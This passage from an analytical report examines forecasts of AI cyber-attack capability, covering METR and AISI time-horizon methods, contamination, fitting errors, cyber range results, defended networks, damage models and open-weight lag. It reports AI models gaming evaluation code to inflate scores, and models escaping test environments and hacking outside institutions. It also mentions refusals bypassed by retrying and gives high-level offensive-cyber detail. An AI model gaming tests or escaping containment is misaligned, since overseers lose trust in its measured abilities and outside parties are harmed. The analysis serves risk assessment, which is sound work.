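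The scoring rule also affects the growth rate. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours if cheating counted as success, though this is an AI-generated news item and so a weak source. GPT-5.4 came out in March, less than four months before METR's report on Sol. The horizon doubled once in that time if cheating is counted as failure, which matches the recent trend, but more than four times, or about once every 26 days, if it is counted as success.

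METR considered none of its three figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A forecaster therefore cannot use that judgment as evidence that the trend has held. Cheating is even harder to define on cyber tasks, because a model that breaks into the scoring program is using the skill being tested.

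A model can also do well because it saw a task or its solution in training. This lengthens its measured horizon, and it makes growth look too fast if newer models have seen more of the tasks. Peters cites analyses in which such exposure raised scores by up to 14 percentage points on some tests and had no effect on others. For a model near 50% with β at 0.6, a 14-point gain in score would almost double the measured horizon.

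About 15% of the tasks in METR's suite are public. When METR removed them, the 50% horizon changed by 5 to 10% for most models, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7.2 hours. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized the research problems. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at this type of problem.

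Training on similar tasks is harder to detect than training on the tasks themselves. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range the best models of 2025 had reached. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company that trained its models on the same topics, even for unrelated reasons, could have raised its measured horizon without a matching gain in general ability. A small cyber suite with few long tasks has the same weakness.

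### Statistical choices

METR also corrected a mistake in its own fitting program on 3 March 2026. The program was supposed to find the values of h and β that best matched a model's results, but it also penalized larger values of β. METR explains that this made every curve slightly too flat, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings. METR's January estimate of an 89-day doubling time since 2024 predates the correction, but a change of 0.32 doublings over the 18 months from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 would raise it only to about 94 days. AISI's study of larger token budgets also used a penalized fit, so its 14-hour horizon may be somewhat too long for the same reason.

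The mistake led METR to test how much its other choices mattered. It fitted 11 alternative curves to each model's results, some with a different shape and some with no assumed shape. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. The table shows how several of METR's checks changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

| Calculation | 50% horizon |
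|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Adjusted for noise, with the same β for all models | 7.9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours |

Every alternative in the table gives a shorter horizon than the standard method. All are within the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last is at its edge. The first and last rows differ by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the recent rate. Most other models' horizons changed less, so the trend up to Opus 4.6 is probably a little too steep. Using the same β for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's standard method did, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* confirmed this.

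The choice of models can bias the trend too. METR fits its trend only to models that beat every earlier horizon. Some of these records are partly due to luck in the tasks or runs, and equally good but unlucky models are left out of the fit. The newest horizons are the least certain, so luck probably inflates them most, which again makes growth look too fast. AISI's check of dropping one model at a time would not reveal this bias if the remaining models had all benefited in the same way. The start date affects the trend more than any of these corrections, as Lyptus's two doubling times show.

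The growth may not be exponential. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fit the data up to March 2025 much better. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because time horizons show no sign of leveling off, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data greatly change the curve's estimated ceiling.

These comparisons cannot predict the future trend reliably, especially when the cyber series is short. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.7 months, and each later one takes the same time as the one before, 10% less, or 10% more. Three doublings then take 14.1, 12.7 or 15.6 months, and these differences are too small to detect with a handful of models that have wide error bars. Ten doublings take 47, 31 or 75 months. METR gives the example of a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, in which the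 assumption about how doubling times change can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### How the evaluators respond

METR and AISI acknowledge most of these weaknesses and still use the measure. METR argues that its most important results were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the estimate that AI would reach tasks of one working month in 2030. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the doubling time, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. This defense works for a series that runs from 2019, but not for the much shorter fits since 2024 that recent forecasts rely on. Newer data have already made the one-month date earlier by a year or more.

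AISI keeps the measure because it shows trends in autonomy and because human times are a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. It admits that models fail some tasks that are quick for people and solve others that people find hard. The Decoder reports that Lyptus has put all its data online, so others can refit its trend with different assumptions.

Cost explains why the suites were so small. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR author wrote that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. METR released longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, but it has also looked for measures that don't depend on task length. One was a randomized trial of how much AI speeds up programmers. METR now considers that design unreliable because some developers refused to take part or held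 back work they expected AI to speed up. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes using evidence from inside AI companies, such as records of incidents and of how much AI speeds up their research.

In May 2026, AISI announced new cyber ranges, with active defenses to make them more like real networks. By December, two OpenAI models had saturated one of them, Zero Energy, so AISI again needs a harder test to measure the best models' progress.

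## What does a forecast cyber horizon say about real attacks?

Suppose a forecast puts the 50% cyber horizon at 40 hours by late 2027. The forecast is about test-like tasks, where the agent knows there is a flaw to find, nobody is guarding the machines, and a researcher has started the run. A real attacker has to get hold of a capable model, find a way in, chain many steps, and avoid defenders.

### From puzzles to whole attacks

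AISI's trend on separate puzzles, adjusted for a larger token budget, suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 would finish the 20-hour range The Last Ones more than half the time, but the model failed all ten attempts. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public set of realistic targets, built at Fudan University, and tested six agents on it to study how they fail in longer attacks.

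The web part consists of 15 real applications, such as WordPress, with 110 security flaws. Of these, 18 were zero-days (flaws not publicly known), 56 were already public, and the researchers planted the other 36. The agent gets only the application's address. The network part consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, 113 of them decoys. The agent gets an entry point and has to take over as many machines as it can. A program checks every claimed success, for example by testing whether the agent read a random string hidden in a database. Each agent made three attempts, with at most two hours and 150 steps on a web application, or two hours and 500 steps on a network.

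| Agent's model | Web flaws, average attempt | Web flaws, any of three attempts | Networks, average attempt | Networks, any of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
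| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The network figures for Opus 4.7 leave out 12 attempts in which the model refused to continue for safety reasons.

Results varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 different web flaws over three attempts and averaged about 18 per attempt, which implies that it found five flaws in all three attempts, 12 in two and 14 in just one. On METR's tasks, by contrast, a model tends to solve a given task every time or never. An attacker who can retry without consequences can find more flaws with an agent whose results vary this much than its average score suggests.

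Finding a weakness was harder than exploiting it. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 hints about where the weaknesses were, its success rate rose to 33.0% on web flaws and 46.3% on the networks. If β is 0.6, as on METR's tasks, the hints helped as much as making the web tasks a third as long and the network tasks half as long. These results suggest a somewhat smaller correction for real targets than Dean's factor of five, although β could differ for these tasks.

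Flaws deeper inside an application were also harder to find. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that took two interactions to reach and 11% of those that took six, so each extra interaction cut its success rate by about a quarter.

On the networks, agents wasted many steps on decoys and often failed to use what they had gained. In one network, the agent had to break into a company wiki, find login details there, use them to open a code repository, and find a flaw in another application's source code. Agents got into the wiki but did not search it systematically, so they missed the rest of the path. PentestGPT-V2, an agent program for security testing, also failed. Searching a wiki for login details probably adds little to the time an expert needs for the attack, so the attack's length in human time would not show how hard this step is for an agent.

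The scores probably understate what these models could do. GPT-5.5 spent an average of 85 minutes on each network, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer budgets might raise success rates. Their benchmark also leaves out phishing, cloud accounts and attacks on Windows domains, the centrally managed networks that many companies use.

### From undefended to defended networks

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) states that the institute's ranges lack the active defenders, defensive software and penalties for triggering alerts that an attacker would face in a well-defended network. When Kimi K3 completed one range, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts, UK AISI / CAISI concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems when directed to and given initial access. AISI's trend line supports an even narrower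 claim, because it is based on puzzles with no surrounding network.

Some of the Fudan networks had defenses, including antivirus software, honeypots (fake services that exist to expose intruders) and an AI defender that reacted to noisy scans or repeated failed logins. When the antivirus software deleted an attacking agent's webshell, a script for running commands on a compromised server, the agent could alter the script and quickly get back in. But agents also kept triggering honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs. Irregular similarly found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but no better at evading detection. A rising cyber horizon is therefore poor evidence that agents are getting stealthier.

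AISI has since tested models against stronger fixed defenses. Its Zero Energy range, built with the security company SpecterOps, simulates a company with separate corporate, management and research networks, protected internal traffic and automated security software on its machines. An agent starts without login details and has to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the research network administrator's password. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody had planted a route to that goal. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

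A small network with good fixed defenses no longer reliably stops the best models. But Help Net Security lists several gaps in the test. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onward. A router error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI plans to fix the error and to test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

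Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also says that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. Forecasters therefore need separate estimates for poorly defended organizations and for those whose staff monitor their networks.

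A simple model shows what changes when people are watching. Suppose defenders detect and expel an intruder at a constant rate, after τ hours on average. If an agent would complete the attack with probability p on an unwatched network and needs T hours of running time, its chance of success is

P = p · exp(−T / τ)

This example assumes that defenders detect an intruder at a constant rate, after τ = 24 hours on average, which is an invented value. An agent that always succeeds on an undefended network and needs T = 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would then succeed 53% of the time. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, it would succeed 17% of the time. Both models have a perfect record on the undefended test, but the faster one would succeed about three times as often on a defended network. A task horizon measures neither T nor τ. A real agent could also slow down to avoid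 notice, which would raise both.

### From capability to use

Two studies by the research organization RAND show how quickly AI's usefulness to unskilled attackers can change. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes both. In the earlier study, novices and more technical users, some with a background in cyber security, worked on CTF challenges. Participants with AI help used leading chatbots of August 2025. The AI help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even when given eight hours.

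The RAND team then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent program from Anthropic, running Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people intervened only when a process hung. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

The second study used newer models and also changed who did the work. In the first, a person did the work and could ask a chatbot for advice, while in the second an agent did the work and the researchers operated it. RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible, but no novices took part in the retest to confirm it. One model also built on progress that a different model had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. RAND treats this as a warning about systems that organizations have only partly cleaned up after an attack,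 but it also means that some solutions may have been easier than the challenge intended.

Even so, a horizon forecast would have missed the size of this change. Opus 4.6 came out about six months after the chatbots in the first study, and the horizon doubles roughly once in that time at Lyptus's recent rate. Over the same period, AI went from giving novices no measurable help to doing the whole task for them. The change depended on agents being able to run commands themselves and being reliable enough to work without a skilled person.

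Attackers also face obstacles unrelated to task length. AISI switched off the models' safeguards in its tests, but it points out in Mathur's report that companies monitor their frontier models and build in safeguards. It adds that an attacker would still need to gain initial access and avoid or outpace a security team.

ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* summarizes the NCSC's figures for September 2025 to August 2026. The agency received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 80 were nationally significant. Among large organizations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: exploiting an application exposed to the internet, exploiting a remote-access service, phishing, or misusing a valid account. Cyber horizons measure skills that matter for the two kinds of exploitation. They measure little of what it takes to fool an employee or buy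 a stolen password, so attacks could grow much faster or slower than horizons. Forecasters cannot use the incident counts to check a horizon trend, because the counts do not separate attacks that used AI.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster, more efficient and able to operate at larger scale, while leaving their goals mostly unchanged. Test results can carry over to real systems. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that in 2026 AI models from US companies escaped their test environments and hacked outside institutions.

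### From a benchmark score to expected damage

To predict harm, a forecaster needs a rule that turns test results into numbers of successful attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, constructed such rules for nine kinds of attack. For each kind, the yearly damage depends on four factors:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

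Murray and colleagues first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They broke each attack into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. For one kind of attack, nine security experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI systems at given levels of performance on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The experts discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models simulating experts supplied estimates for the other kinds of attack. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined all the estimates into a distribution of total damage.

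A small example with invented numbers shows how modest increases in several factors multiply. If 20 groups each make five attempts a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $2 million in damage per success, the damage totals $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 30, the attempts to six, the success rate to 15% and the damage per success to $2.2 million, the total nearly triples to $59 million, although no factor rises by more than half. No single factor dominated in Murray and colleagues' results either. In their models, the AI systems of the time already raised total risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and systems able to solve all the benchmark tasks would raise it much further.

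A trend forecast would supply the benchmark score in this model. The forecaster predicts a horizon for a future date and uses the success curve to work out how many tasks a model would solve. With a 50% horizon of three hours and β at 0.6, for instance, a model would solve 72% of one-hour tasks. The expert estimates then translate the score into the four factors. This approach partly avoids the problem with undefended tests, because the starting values come from real attacks on defended targets. The experts still have to guess how much of a gain on puzzles would carry over to such targets.

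The experts' estimates differed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, which is where forecasters need them most. They also differed more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success. The simulated experts gave lower risk estimates than the human experts, with more confidence. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

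The model also became outdated quickly. In April 2026, four months after the model's publication, Mythos Preview solved nearly all of Cybench, so a higher forecast for later models can hardly change that input. Horizons could keep rising, but the experts linked attack success to benchmark scores, not to horizons. To estimate what a 40-hour horizon means for damage, a forecaster would have to consult experts again.

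### How soon do capabilities spread?

Safeguards and monitoring on closed models become much less effective once an open-weight model has similar skills, since anyone can run it privately and remove its safeguards. AISI got around the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, by trying again. So forecasters want to know how long open-weight models take to catch up, and it would be convenient if they could use the lag in general capabilities to estimate the lag in cyber capabilities.

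Epoch AI puts the general lag at about four months. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, measured a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks covering five domains. Most of the cyber figures fall between these two.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | about 4 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | about 8 |
| Lyptus, GLM-5 | Cyber horizon | 5.7 |
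| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | just under 7 |
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |

The general lag is only a rough guide to the size of the cyber lag. The two general figures are as far apart as AISI's highest and lowest cyber figures for 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best single test because it has both general and cyber measurements. Its general lag was eight months, but it was five months behind on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, its lag may have been longer than eight months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the leading cyber model at the time.

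CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which supports AISI's four-month estimate. AISI considers its range result weaker evidence, because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or endurance. But the pattern fits the Fudan results, in which long chains exposed weaknesses that single exploits did not. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to security knowledge than to difficulty staying reliable and efficient over long operations. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Closed models first solved some in early 2026, and Kimi K3, released in July, now has too, about half a year behind or a little less.

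The gap is wider in exploit writing. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in the joint test by AISI and CAISI, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. GLM-5.2 had scored 24%. On The Last Ones, the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 rivals top US models on general benchmarks, so a forecast based only on those would have predicted a much smaller cyber gap.

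The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, may explain the difference. A US official has accused Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, of doing this with Anthropic's models. General skills would plausibly transfer more easily than exploit writing if the stronger model refuses to write exploits, but this is still a hypothesis, and it assumes the allegation is true.

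If the frontier horizon doubles steadily every 4.7 months, open-weight models that lag by four months have a horizon 1.8 times shorter than the frontier's, and those that lag by seven months have one 2.8 times shorter. Sudden jumps are harder to account for, because AISI warns that its estimated lag of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's failure to write full exploits suggests that some of the capabilities gained in a jump reach open models more slowly than others.

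Haigh nonetheless applies a lag of four to six months to Astra and expects open models with comparable cyber ability during 2027. Astra was released in September 2026, so his lag would put them between January and March 2027. A seven-month lag would put them in April, and a ten-month lag, the top of AISI's 2025 range, in July. All of these dates fall in 2027, so the disagreement about the lag doesn't change his forecast for the year, though it would change a forecast for a particular month.

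When open models catch up, they may also be far cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one Opus run. If nobody is watching the network, the extra attempts partly offset the model's lower reliability.
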